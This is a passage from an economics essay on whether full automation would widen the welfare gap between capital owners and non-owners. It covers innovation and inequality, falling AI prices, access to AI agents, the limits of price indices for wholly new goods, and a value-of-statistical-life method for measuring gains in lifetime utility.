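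*Engel's Treadmill* (2023) describes a similar process, in which rising incomes turn luxuries into necessities and inventors move on to new luxuries. In such an economy, non-owners keep getting new goods, but owners always have newer ones.

### What the very rich buy

Capital owners after full automation might not behave like Jaravel's richest group, which included any household earning more than about $100,000. *The Innovation Engel Curve* (Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2026) examines much richer people. It matches 2.1 billion financial transactions by 604,499 American households between 2015 and 2019 to the patents of the companies that sold to them.

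Carvalho and colleagues call a company a luxury firm if more than half of its sales go to the 1 per cent of households that spend the most. These households spend about 30 per cent of their budgets at luxury firms, while everybody else spends less than 1 per cent. Luxury firms had an average of 5.8 patents, compared with 12.8 for other firms. Across all their purchases, the top 1 per cent by income buy goods that are 22 to 35 per cent less innovation-intensive than other people's, depending on how the researchers count patents.

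Carvalho and colleagues argue that rich people soon have as much as they want of each mass-market product and spend the rest of their money on exclusive things that depend on scarce skilled work. A billionaire may have the same phone as her driver but also employ a tailor, a chef and a yacht crew. In their model, only mass-market demand pays for new kinds of goods, so greater inequality slows growth. They estimate that greater inequality explains 40 per cent of the fall in American growth from 2.13 per cent a year in the 1980s to 1.65 per cent in the 2010s.

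Some writers ask who will buy mass-produced goods if the gains from AI automation go to a few households. The American union leader Walter Reuther raised this problem decades ago, when a Ford manager asked him how he would collect union dues from machines. Reuther replied that he was more worried about how to sell cars to them.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Du and colleagues that companies with richer customers patent more. But Du and colleagues study packaged goods and count roughly the richest tenth of households as rich. Perhaps invention mostly serves comfortable professionals, while the very rich spend more on handmade things. Patents also miss a lot of invention, such as a new surgical technique or a better way to run a private school.

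If the pattern continued after full automation, new technology would mostly reach both groups at about the same time, which would keep the welfare gap narrow, though there would be less new technology for everyone. But the model assumes that exclusive goods require human labour and that nobody invents new kinds of them. After full automation, machines could make exclusive goods too, and owners who wanted new kinds could use machines to invent them.

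### When non-owners have a small share of spending

It is easy to assume that if non-owners account for only a sliver of the economy, nobody will design anything for them. That is true only if their total spending is small. Suppose a good costs F to design and almost nothing to copy. A firm will design it for non-owners if their total spending on it is at least F. If F is $1 billion and non-owners would spend one ten-thousandth of their budgets on the good, the decision looks like this:

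| All consumer spending | Non-owners' share | Their spending on the good | Worth designing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion | 60% | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| $20 trillion | 6% | $120 million | No |
| $200 trillion | 6% | $1.2 billion | Yes |

A tenfold fall in non-owners' share of total spending does not delay their access to new goods if total spending grows tenfold, because they still spend the same amount. Their share of consumer spending may also be much larger than their share of income, because many owners reinvest most of what they earn. If owners receive 95 per cent of income and spend a twentieth of what they receive, while non-owners spend everything they get, non-owners account for about half of all consumer spending.

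The cost of design, F, might rise above $1 billion. If the machines that design goods could earn ten times as much working for owners, F would rise to $10 billion and the good in the bottom row would no longer be worth designing. Non-owners' share of spending would then matter. This is less of a problem if machines that can do research are plentiful, because firms could then pursue every project that covers its costs.

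This test doesn't apply to the many goods that both owners and non-owners want. Once owners have paid for the design of a cancer drug, a firm gains by selling it to anyone who can pay more than the cost of making another dose. Non-owners' spending has to cover F only for goods that owners don't want, such as a vaccine for a disease that rich people rarely catch.

*IneQuality* (Bornstein and Peter, 2026) presents a model in which firms with a lot of market power make their low-end products worse so that richer customers won't switch to them. Firms with strong competitors can't do this because their customers would leave. So if a few companies controlled most production after full automation, non-owners could get a new good quickly but in a deliberately worse version.

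Economists disagree about whether concentrated wealth speeds up invention overall. Foellmi and Zweimüller (2006), in *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations*, point out that it gives inventors customers who will pay high prices, but can leave most people too poor to form a mass market. In their model the high prices matter more, so inequality raises growth. According to Du and colleagues, a later model by Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller gives the fastest growth at a moderate level of inequality, because it also includes research that makes existing goods cheaper.

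### AI as a new good

AI is probably the best current example of a good that starts out expensive and quickly becomes cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

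The price of a given level of AI ability falls fastest just after AI first reaches that level, by 66 per cent a quarter. Two years later, it is falling by 32 per cent a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. One reader objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may come from a subsidy that won't last.

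Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu estimates that list prices for models of equal measured capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of about 10 to 59 per cent, but finds no fall in the last six months of that period. Roodman and Bye track the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones. The lowest price is more relevant to someone on a small budget, who can switch to whichever model does the job for least.

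The difference is large when turned into waiting times. Using the same formula as for the Model T, and assuming that prices keep falling at the same rate, the non-owner would wait this long:

| Yearly fall in price | Owner's budget is 100 times hers | Owner's budget is 10,000 times hers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Model T) | 43 years | 86 years |
| 40% (Zhu) | 9 years | 18 years |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |

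Neither estimate shows how fast the price of finished work is falling. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but the data were thin, covering only 14 of the 87 models that mark the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result. A non-owner could get cheap answers to exam questions years before she could afford an AI that reliably handles her legal dispute.

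Access to AI doesn't depend only on the prices AI companies charge. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best freely available models that run on a home computer's graphics card lagged the most advanced AI by a year or less. But a company can also keep its strongest model for itself or a few chosen customers, and governments can restrict who may use it. Price data leave out models that are not on sale.

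Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that access to AI agents, which carry out long tasks for their users, can be unequal. Some people may have no agent, others may have a worse one, and rich people may have more of them. They expect most people to get basic agents, while the best agents and the largest teams of them go to those who can pay. They also think good agents could help poorer people, for example by filling in forms and claiming benefits for them.

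The number of agents could matter for quite some time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. That is about one for every four people, and an owner might want thousands. But the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Our latest work*. If the number of agents grew at the same pace, 2 billion would become about 9 billion a year later.

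How much a delay hurts also depends on what people use their AI agents for. A non-owner who uses a two-year-old agent to plan a holiday or learn Spanish probably loses very little. But if she negotiates her rent with a landlord whose agent is two years ahead of hers, she may get a worse deal every time, even though her agent improves each year.

### Longer lives and better minds

With most goods, a non-owner who waits ten years loses ten years of use and then has what the owner has. This isn't true of a treatment that greatly extends life, because some people will die while they wait. Penicillin was cheap by 1946, for example, but in 1941 a policeman in Oxford who had begun to recover from a severe infection died after his doctors ran out of the drug.

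Suppose a treatment lets people live to 1,000, and non-owners get it ten years after owners. In a rich country about 1 per cent of people die each year, so roughly a tenth of non-owners would die during the wait. If they died at about 80, each would lose 920 years. The ten-year delay would therefore shorten non-owners' lives by about 92 years on average. The losses would be very uneven, since more than half of Americans aged 80 die before 90, while nearly all teenagers would live to get the treatment.

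A ceiling on yearly utility doesn't limit the gap in lifetime utility, so even a short delay in getting this one good to people who are not rich could outweigh decades in which the rest of the welfare gap narrows.

The delay could be short, because many drugs are cheap to make once designed, and voters would put enormous pressure on any government that let them die for lack of one. Rich owners might also bring the treatment forward for everyone. If their money produced it fifteen years earlier, and non-owners got it ten years after the owners did, non-owners would still have it five years sooner than in a world without such rich people. Lifespans would be more unequal, but fewer non-owners would die before the treatment reached them.

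These arguments are much weaker if the treatment is something like continuous organ replacement, which might stay expensive for as long as energy and materials do. The delay could then last many lifetimes.

Late access to cognitive enhancement could do lasting harm if the enhancement works only at a certain age. Suppose a treatment makes people far better at learning, but only if they receive it before birth. If it reaches non-owners twenty years after owners, everyone born to non-owners in those twenty years misses it for life, however cheap it later becomes. The same delay would do less lasting harm with a treatment that works on adults, because people could catch up when the price fell.

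Today an advantage in learning would also bring higher pay, which could buy further advantages for the next generation. After full automation that link would be weaker, because wages would make up little of anyone's income and a clever person would add little to what machines could already do. Enhanced people might still enjoy life more or have more political influence. If owners used that influence to keep the treatment scarce, people who were at first waiting for the price to fall might never get it.

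## Why price indices fail when goods are wholly new

When Patel and Mowshowitz disagreed about owning galaxies, they imagined that everyone else would have a real income of $10 million a year. Real income is money income adjusted for price changes, using a price index that compares the cost of living at two dates. Without an index, nobody can tell whether a non-owner with $1 million a year in 2045 lives twice as well as she does now or a thousand times as well.

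A price index matters much less for comparing two people at the same date. If an owner spends $5 million in 2045, a non-owner spends $50,000 and both pay the same prices, the owner can buy a hundred times as much of anything. The index is essential for measuring how much each has gained since 2025, and so whether the spending gap has widened in real terms.

### How an index works

Suppose the only goods are bread and films, each costs $1, and a woman with $100 buys 50 of each. A year later, bread still costs $1 but a film costs 25 cents. A fixed-basket index compares the cost of her original purchases at the two dates. The 50 loaves and 50 films now cost $62.50, so the index falls from 100 to 62.5, and by this measure her $100 buys as much as $160 did before.

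This understates her gain, because she will watch more films now that they are cheap. *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) describes the ideal that official price indices try to approximate, a cost-of-living index based on the income a person would need to be as well off as before. If the woman's utility is √(bread × films), she now needs only $50, since 25 loaves and 100 films give her the same utility as 50 of each. The index falls to 50, so her $100 is worth $200 at the old prices.

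Statisticians can't observe utility, but they can get close to this answer by updating the basket often, a method called chain-weighting. Suppose the price of a film falls to 50 cents by midyear and to 25 cents by the end of the year. The original basket gets a quarter cheaper in the first half of the year. The woman then switches to 50 loaves and 100 films, and this new basket gets a quarter cheaper in the second half. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.75 gives an index of about 56.

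| Method | Index in year 2 | What $100 is worth at year 1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed basket | 62.5 | $160 |
| Chain-weighting, two steps | 56.3 | $178 |
| Cost of living | 50 | $200 |

With frequent enough updates, the chained index would get as close to 50 as anyone liked. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth (growth in a country's total output, adjusted for prices) in a similar way. As Trammell explains, they average the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. If a good accounts for 20 per cent of spending and its quantity grows by 1 per cent, it adds 0.2 per cent to the total.

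### Prices for goods that nobody sold

A price index compares prices at two dates, and a wholly new good has no price at the earlier one. Statisticians can add the good to the basket once it is on sale, but they record only later changes in its price and leave out what people gained when it arrived.

In 1940 the British economist John Hicks suggested filling in the missing price with the reservation price, the price at which demand for the good falls to zero. The arrival of the good then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one. Suppose a woman would buy no concert tickets at $50 and buys six a year when they go on sale at $20. If her demand rises in a straight line as the price falls, she gains half of $30 × 6, or $90 a year.

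Hausman applied this method to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. He estimated a reservation price of $7.14, about twice the average price of $3.48, and a total gain to Americans of $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents each. About a quarter of the cereal Americans ate came from brands less than ten years old. If those brands' reservation prices were also twice their actual prices, an index that left out their arrival would overstate the price of cereal by about 25 per cent.

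Hausman reduced this figure to 20 per cent to allow for market power. General Mills already sold Honey-Nut Cheerios, and the new cereal let it charge more for them because some customers put off by the higher price would buy the new cereal instead.

The reservation price is uncertain because the data include no prices as high as $7.14, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of demand beyond the observed prices. A more cautious method, which extends the demand curve in a straight line from the actual price, gives a reservation price between $5.55 and $5.94.

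Timothy Bresnahan, who co-edited the book in which Hausman's chapter appeared, had a more serious objection. To estimate how shoppers respond to prices, you need price changes unrelated to changes in demand. Hausman assumed that when a brand's price rose in several cities at once, its costs had risen. But a national advertising campaign could also raise the price everywhere while making people buy more. Shoppers would then seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the new cereal would seem more valuable than it is. Bresnahan remained unconvinced that a "me, too" product could be such a poor substitute for other cereals.

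Hausman's estimate for this brand is probably too high, then, but the general method is sound for a good that resembles existing ones. It is much less useful for something like antibiotics. A dying man might pay everything he owns for them, so their reservation price, the price at which nobody would buy them, depends on how rich the richest buyer is. In 1836 it would probably have been close to Rothschild's entire fortune.

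### Feenstra's correction for variety

The economist Robert Feenstra devised a method in 1994 that avoids estimating the missing price. He assumed that the elasticity of substitution between any two products is the same number, σ. The larger σ is, the more readily people switch between products when relative prices change. Suppose new products take a share s of spending and no old products disappear. The price index for the products on sale at both dates must then be multiplied by

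(1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1)).

If s is 10 per cent and σ is 2, the correction is 0.9, so the cost of living is 10 per cent lower than the uncorrected index implies and the same income buys 11.1 per cent more. The gain is smaller when the new products have close substitutes.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from new products with 10% of spending |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 11.1% |
| 1.1 | 187% |
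| 1.01 | about 3.8 million % |

The first three results come from Diewert and Feenstra's *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (2022), and the last two apply the same formula to lower elasticities. The correction needs only spending shares and σ, so Diewert and Feenstra think statistical agencies could use it routinely.

They also warn that the formula may overstate the gains. It implies that a few people would keep buying a product at any price, so the product's reservation price is infinite. When Diewert and Feenstra compared it with a more flexible model of demand, using frozen juice sales from one Chicago-area shop, Feenstra's formula gave gains about six times as large. Hausman found a similar problem with cereal. When he assumed that all brands were equally close substitutes, his estimate of the value of the new Cheerios roughly tripled.

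Better data can't fix the problem at the bottom of the table, because the gain grows without limit as σ falls towards 1, and at 1 the formula has no finite answer. Trammell's model of new goods has σ below 1, so the correction that works for orange juice fails for the inventions that matter most to the welfare gap.

### The price of light and the value of free goods

Another approach is to price what a good does for people. The economist William Nordhaus did this for light by measuring the brightness of fires, lamps and bulbs and working out the cost of a fixed amount of light. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* illustrates the problem this avoids with travellers who switch from ships to planes. An index that simply replaced the boat fare with a higher air fare would record a price rise, although the travellers chose to pay more for a faster journey.

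Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that traditional indices had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800. Over 190 years, that is an error of 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points a year. In a radio programme that WFDD transcribed, the presenters and Nordhaus said that a day's labour bought ten minutes of light in ancient Babylon, five hours with a nineteenth-century kerosene lamp and about 20,000 hours in the 1990s.

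The method works because enough candles can do much of what a light bulb does. But a worker who can afford 4,000 times as much light as his great-grandfather doesn't have evenings that are 4,000 times better, because more light adds little once he has enough. Even a perfect index of this kind measures cost and is a poor guide to utility. For some goods, the comparison can't be made at all. No amount of bloodletting cures an infection, so it and antibiotics have no common measure like brightness.

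Free goods raise a different problem, since a free map on a phone has no price and takes no share of spending. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have proposed a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for "benefits"). According to Trammell, the researchers regularly ask people how much money they would accept to give up particular products, especially free software. If a woman would accept no less than $40 a month to give up her map, GDP-B adds $480 a year to her consumption.

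Such surveys could mislead if used to compare owners with non-owners. With log utility, an owner who spends a thousand times as much as a non-owner needs a thousand times as much money to make up for the same loss of utility. So if a free map is equally useful to both, the non-owner might ask for $480 to give it up and the owner for $480,000. Adding up the dollars would make it look as though nearly all the benefit went to the owner.

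### When no income is high enough

In a talk, Trammell says that when goods are wholly new, there may be no correct number for how much consumption has grown. Suppose official figures show that an American today consumes 80 times as much as an Italian did in 1500. That seems too low, since few Americans would swap their lives for 80 times what that Italian bought. Many economists conclude that the figures overstate inflation and that a better index would give a larger number, perhaps 500 or 5,000. Trammell calls this "the common mistake".

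For goods that do something entirely new, Nordhaus proposed finding the income that would make a person with only the old goods as well off as she is with her actual income and the new goods. Trammell objects that if the new goods raise the utility ceiling far enough, no such income exists.

The exponential formula from the discussion of new goods shows how the method fails. Each good provides at most 1 unit of utility, and all goods cost the same. The table compares a world with ten goods to an earlier world with only one.

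| Budget with ten goods | Utility | Budget needed with one good | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.05 | 0.997 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | none | undefined |

For someone with a budget of 0.5, the nine new goods are worth as much as a one-third increase in income, and an index that left them out would be biased in the usual way. The correction rises steeply with the budget. Above a budget of about 1.05, no correction exists, because utility is higher than any amount of the single old good could provide. A non-owner with a budget of 0.5 and an owner with a budget of 3 pay the same prices, but real income at the old prices can be defined only for the non-owner.

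The imagined real income of $10 million a year could therefore mean two things. It could mean enough to buy $10 million worth of the goods on sale in 2025, which would include a mansion and a private jet but no cure for a disease that was incurable in 2025. Or it could mean a life as good as $10 million could buy in 2025, which someone in 2045 might get for much less. Many lives in 2045 could be better than any amount of money could buy in 2025, so no income in 2025 dollars would be equivalent to them.

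A better index would still have this problem if, as is normal for an index of total consumption, it had to double when every quantity doubled. In Trammell's society of horses, such an index would rise without limit while utility stayed below its ceiling. Trammell concluded on an Epoch AI podcast that "real GDP is not a quantity".

The comparison works in the opposite direction if the old goods are still for sale. In the example, someone with an unlimited supply of the single good gets 1 unit of utility, and that much utility costs 1.05 in the world with ten goods. So a person in 2045 could work out how much money would buy a life as good as a billionaire's in 2025, even though a billionaire in 2025 could not do the same for a life in 2045.

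### Food and string quartets

Real GDP could move in the opposite direction from welfare even if every new good arrived at its reservation price, so that no gain was missing from the figures. Trammell and Jones show this with an economy that at first produces only food, in amounts that grow by 5 per cent a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances soon grows by 1 per cent a year.

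The utility from each good has a limit, so as food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their budgets on concerts, just as spending shifts to human work in Trammell's model of machine-made goods. GDP growth is the average of 5 per cent growth in food and 1 per cent growth in concerts, weighted by their shares of spending. It is 4 per cent a year when concerts take a quarter of spending, 3 per cent when they take half, and 1.4 per cent when they take nine-tenths. In the long run it falls to 1 per cent.

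In the simplest version of Trammell's example, people have as much food as they would have had if quartets had not been invented, and they have music as well. But if growth averages 3 per cent instead of 5 for fifty years, measured GDP ends up 62 per cent lower than it would have been without the invention.

The result also depends on the order in which changes happen, a problem economists call path dependence. Suppose utility is ln f + s, where f is the amount of food and s is the number of concerts. A person then spends s dollars on concerts for every dollar she spends on food. In both histories below, food grows a hundredfold and concerts go from none to nine. The histories differ only in which change happens first.

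| Order | Effect of food growth on GDP | Effect of concerts on GDP | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food first | × 100 | × 10 | 1,000-fold |
| Concerts first | × 1.6 | × 10 | 16-fold |

Both histories end with the same food and the same concerts. Growth in food adds much less to GDP in the second because food takes only a tenth of spending by then. If the musicians in the second history later stopped playing, GDP would fall to 1.6 times its starting level, whereas the same amount of food in an economy that had never had music would give a GDP 100 times the starting level.

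This can't happen if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. We can then measure utility, U, on a scale that doubles when every quantity doubles. Each good's share of spending equals x·m/U, where x is its quantity and m is its marginal utility on that scale. The share-weighted average of the goods' growth rates therefore equals the growth rate of U. Since U depends only on what people have, the order of events makes no difference.

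But real preferences aren't homothetic. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Index-number specialists have known about path dependence since at least the 1970s, though Trammell thinks too many other economists have forgotten it.

GDP still seems useful because it rises with prosperity in most comparisons. People are usually better off in countries and decades with higher GDP. Trammell argues that we can't use these patterns to judge which of two possible futures is better. He imagines an economy in which output of food grows by 5 per cent a year, quartets by 2.5 per cent, haircuts by 1.7 per cent and so on, with each new good growing more slowly than the last. The more goods people invent, the better off they are and the slower GDP grows, although in any one year the countries with higher GDP would still be more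 prosperous.

### Ordinary growth during an explosion of abundance

In August 2026, Trammell argued that full automation could bring an explosion of abundance while real GDP grew at an ordinary rate, or even more slowly than today. His example is books. Anyone can open *The Canterbury Tales* for free in as many browser windows as they like, so the supply of copies is in effect infinite. This adds nothing to GDP growth today because nobody spends money on those copies. People spend it on new books, which are still scarce.

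Trammell formalizes this argument in a model with an endless range of goods, each of which eventually becomes free. As a good approaches the date when it becomes free, its quantity grows faster and faster, but its share of spending shrinks so that the growth rate multiplied by the share stays constant. GDP therefore grows at a constant 400 per cent per period, even though the supply of every good explodes in turn. A period can be any length, and if it is 200 years, GDP grows by 2 per cent a year.

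There is a strong argument that growth would be much faster. If robots can make everything, including more robots, and people reinvest a steady share of output, the number of robots grows exponentially and GDP grows with it. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so machines might eventually copy themselves at least that fast. Robots working at 100 times human speed might also get through a thousand years of ordinary economic history in ten, making GDP grow about 100 times as fast as it otherwise would.

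Trammell accepts both arguments are powerful. His central case under full automation is growth six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's. But both arguments assume robots would make the same things people would have made, only faster. Robots might also invent many new goods that are slow to multiply at first, and these would lower average growth.

The technology that automated existing work could also create the new goods, which might explain why spending would move to slow-growing goods just as AI made production much faster. A sceptic could attribute the shift only to the familiar problem of slow-growing services, which has reduced measured growth for decades. But then spending would have moved with or without AI, and the timing would be a strange coincidence.

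Trammell gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, including a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, holds it back. Ten times the present rate would still be about 30 per cent a year for the world economy, far above ordinary growth. So he thinks ordinary growth is possible, but his forecast mostly shows how hard the growth rate is to predict.

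Holding prices fixed at today's levels wouldn't help. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at today's prices would be enormous, yet most people's lives would change little. Trammell and Jones instead estimate welfare from what people pay to reduce their risk of death, which requires no price index.

After full automation, the rate of GDP growth would not prove whether non-owners' lives were stagnating or improving. If a government raised transfers only in line with a price index, non-owners could keep buying what they used to buy, but they might never be able to afford the goods that owners had started to enjoy.

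### Different indices for rich and poor

Rich and poor people buy different things, so they need different price indices. Suppose bread keeps its price while luxuries become 75 per cent cheaper. A non-owner with $50,000 spends 80 per cent of it on bread, an owner with $5 million spends 10 per cent on bread, and both spend the rest on luxuries. Using a fixed basket for each, the non-owner's cost of living falls to 85 per cent of its old level and the owner's to 32.5 per cent.

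| Index used | Non-owner's real spending | Owner's real spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (money spending) | $50,000 | $5 million | 100 |
| Hers for both | $58,800 | $5.9 million | 100 |
| His for both | $153,800 | $15.4 million | 100 |
| Each person's own | $58,800 | $15.4 million | 262 |

If the same index is applied to both people, it cancels out and the ratio between them is the same as in money. Official figures that adjust everyone's income with one national index therefore can't show a change in inequality that comes from prices. With separate indices, the spending gap has widened by a factor of 2.6, although neither person's income has changed. Jaravel's scanner data suggest that actual prices have moved in the owner's favour, at least in American shops.

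The welfare gap may have narrowed all the same, if the owner already had nearly all the luxuries he wanted.

### Following people as they get richer

Separate indices don't fully solve the problem, because people's spending patterns change as they get richer. A chained index for the non-owner would use a poor person's basket in early years and a rich person's in later years, so it wouldn't measure the cost of any single standard of living.

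Trammell and Jones list several attempts to correct for this, including work by Jaravel and Lashkari (2024) and by Baqaee and Burstein (2023). Jaravel and Lashkari measure a person's real consumption by how much money would give her the same standard of living at the prices of one chosen year. The growth of her real consumption is then

(growth of her spending − inflation in what she buys)/(1 + Λ).

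The new term, Λ, is the percentage by which her cost of living, relative to the chosen year, would be higher if she were 1 per cent richer in real terms. If her spending grows by 5 per cent and her own inflation is 2 per cent, an ordinary chained index gives real growth of 3 per cent. But if being 10 per cent richer would make her cost of living 1 per cent higher relative to the chosen year, Λ is 0.1 and her real growth is only about 2.7 per cent. When preferences are homothetic, Λ is zero and no correction is needed. Jaravel and Lashkari estimate Λ by comparing inflation for households with different incomes.

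Baqaee and Burstein keep the standard of living fixed. They weight each price change by the budget shares that a person with unchanging tastes and a fixed level of utility would have chosen at the prices of the time. Suppose health care takes 5 per cent of a poor family's budget and 20 per cent of a rich family's, and its price rises 3 percentage points a year faster than other prices. If the shares respond only to income, this adds 0.15 points a year to inflation at the poor family's standard of living and 0.6 points at the rich family's. For a family that climbs steadily from one standard to the other, a chained index would add about 0.4 points a year, which is wrong for both standards.

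These corrections remove the assumption that rich and poor divide their budgets in the same way, and with it the path dependence. But they still require knowing or estimating the price of every good at both dates, so a new good again needs a reservation price. Jaravel and Lashkari's comparison of households also assumes that people with similar observable characteristics have the same preferences, and it needs data on households at each relevant standard of living. No household in 2025 lives as well as an owner might in 2045, so a 2025 survey could not show what that life would have cost.

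The choice of reference year could also greatly change the size of the gap. Suppose that in the world with one good, a non-owner has a budget of 0.5 and an owner has an unlimited budget. At that world's prices, the ratio of the owner's real income to the non-owner's is infinite. At the prices of the later world with ten goods, a life as good as the non-owner's would cost 0.40 and a life as good as the owner's would cost 1.05, so the ratio is only 2.6 to 1. Rothschild's advantage over a London labourer looks smaller in the same way now that a modest income can buy antibiotics, and the gap of 2045 might look just as small to people in 2065.

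## Measuring the welfare gap without a price index

Employers usually have to pay extra to fill dangerous jobs. The extra pay shows roughly how much money workers want in return for a small added risk of death, and so how much they value the rest of their lives. In 2026 Trammell and Jones proposed using this trade-off to measure how much better people's lives have become. Their method doesn't require comparing prices at two dates, so it might track the welfare gap between capital owners and non-owners even if the goods they buy change completely.

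### From danger pay to utility

Faster, Please! gives the example of workers who will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year in return for $1,000. Ten thousand such workers would together receive $10 million, and on average one of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL), although it is not an amount for which anyone would agree to die.

A worker who dies loses all the utility she could expect from the rest of her life. Call this W. A 1-in-10,000 risk costs her W/10,000, and the extra pay gives her 1,000 × m, where m is the marginal utility of a dollar. If she finds the deal only just acceptable, the two amounts are equal, so W is $10 million × m. In general,

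W = VSL × m.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) alone can't measure utility, because it also rises when money matters less to people. A millionaire may pay more than a cleaner for a safer car simply because he will hardly miss the money.

Nobody can observe m directly, but we can infer how fast it changes from how much people save. Suppose a woman can earn interest at a rate r and discounts the future at a rate δ. If she is content with how much she saves, moving one more dollar from this year to next would leave her no better or worse off, so the marginal utility of a dollar must be falling at a rate of about r − δ. If it were falling more slowly, she would save more. With interest at 5 per cent and a discount rate of 1 per cent, a dollar next year will be worth about 4 per cent less to her then than a dollar is now.

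Since W is VSL multiplied by m, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + δ − r.

Inflation cancels out of this formula. If everyone expects prices and wages to rise 3 points faster each year, the dollar amount workers want for taking the same risk will also grow 3 points faster, and lenders will want 3 points more interest. According to Trammell and Jones's figures, American VSL grew by 10.6 per cent a year in ordinary dollars in the 1940s, and the interest rate was 1.5 per cent. With time preference at 1 per cent, lifetime utility grew by 10.1 per cent a year. Adjusting for inflation lowers VSL growth to 5.2 per cent and the interest rate to −3.9 per cent, which still gives lifetime utility growth of 10.1 per cent.

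New goods need no special treatment either. If a new medicine makes life better, people will pay more to stay alive. If people expect to have more worth buying in future, they will save even at lower interest rates. The formula also covers things that nobody buys, such as falling crime or cleaner air.

### Americans since 1940

Trammell and Jones find that Americans' lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. The standard method, which puts real consumption into a fixed utility function, implies that it roughly doubled. In Trammell's version of the standard method, yearly utility is the logarithm of consumption divided by $1,000, so living on $1,000 a year is no better than death. On that scale, yearly utility in 2024 was 1.89 times its 1940 level.

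The VSL figures up to 1980 come from *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2003), which uses five censuses to compare the wages of men in safer and more dangerous industries. A construction worker was about ten times as likely as a factory worker to die at work in 1940, and about three times as likely in 1980. The series stops in 1980 because later fatality statistics are not comparable. Trammell and Jones extend the series with the VSL of $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2024, and calculate that lifetime utility rose nearly sevenfold. If they assume instead that VSL grew in proportion to income, the rise is about fivefold.

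The result depends heavily on which interest rate reflects people's saving decisions. Trammell and Jones take the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, and add 1 point because investors accept a low return on something so safe and easy to sell. A higher rate means that the value of a dollar fell faster. Each extra point reduces utility growth by a point a year, and over 84 years this cuts the final figure by more than half. These are the results when VSL grows in proportion to income:

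| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.0 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

If the right rate is 4 points above the Treasury bill rate, Americans' lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Trammell and Jones also assume that savers can buy annuities, which pay a higher return because the issuer keeps the money of people who die early. In March 2026 slides, they calculated that dropping this assumption would raise the increase since 1940 to between 13-fold and 17-fold.

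The timing also looks odd, because with Costa and Kahn's figures, growth in the 1940s alone multiplies lifetime utility by about 2.7, while from 1980 to 2024 lifetime utility falls by 0.5 per cent a year. The fall may come from joining two different kinds of estimate, since the early figures are for young men and the government's figure is for everyone. Trammell worries that, for this reason, extending the series past 1980 may teach us little. The fall disappears if VSL rose in line with nominal income, which grew by more than 4 per cent a year.

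Taken literally, a fivefold rise means that an American today should accept almost an 80 per cent risk of immediate death to avoid living the rest of her life as people lived in 1940, which is very hard to believe. Trammell suggests other factors that could have inflated the figure. VSL may have grown more slowly than Costa and Kahn estimate, or workers may once have underestimated the dangers of their jobs. People may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to the quality of their lives, such as no longer believing in heaven. Or people may have saved for an economic catastrophe that never came, in which case the value of a dollar fell faster than they expected. He treats the result as weak evidence for each of these explanations, as well as for faster growth in utility.

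Some of the extra growth is probably real. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study by two MIT researchers who used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogues and adjust prices for improvements in quality. They found that Americans' consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with about 10-fold under existing price indices. But Faster, Please! reports that Trammell and Jones describe their own calculation as "just suggestive".

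### Applying the formula to owners and non-owners

Trammell and Jones apply their formula to a typical American. The extension to two groups here is original and not something they propose. If owners and non-owners have the same time preference, δ cancels, and

growth of (owner's W ÷ non-owner's W) = difference in VSL growth − difference in interest rates.

Suppose that after full automation an owner's VSL grows much faster than a non-owner's, but he also earns more on his safe savings.

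| | Non-owner | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of VSL | 5% | 9% |
| Time preference | 1% | 1% |
| Interest rate | 3% | 6% |
| Growth of lifetime utility | 3% | 4% |

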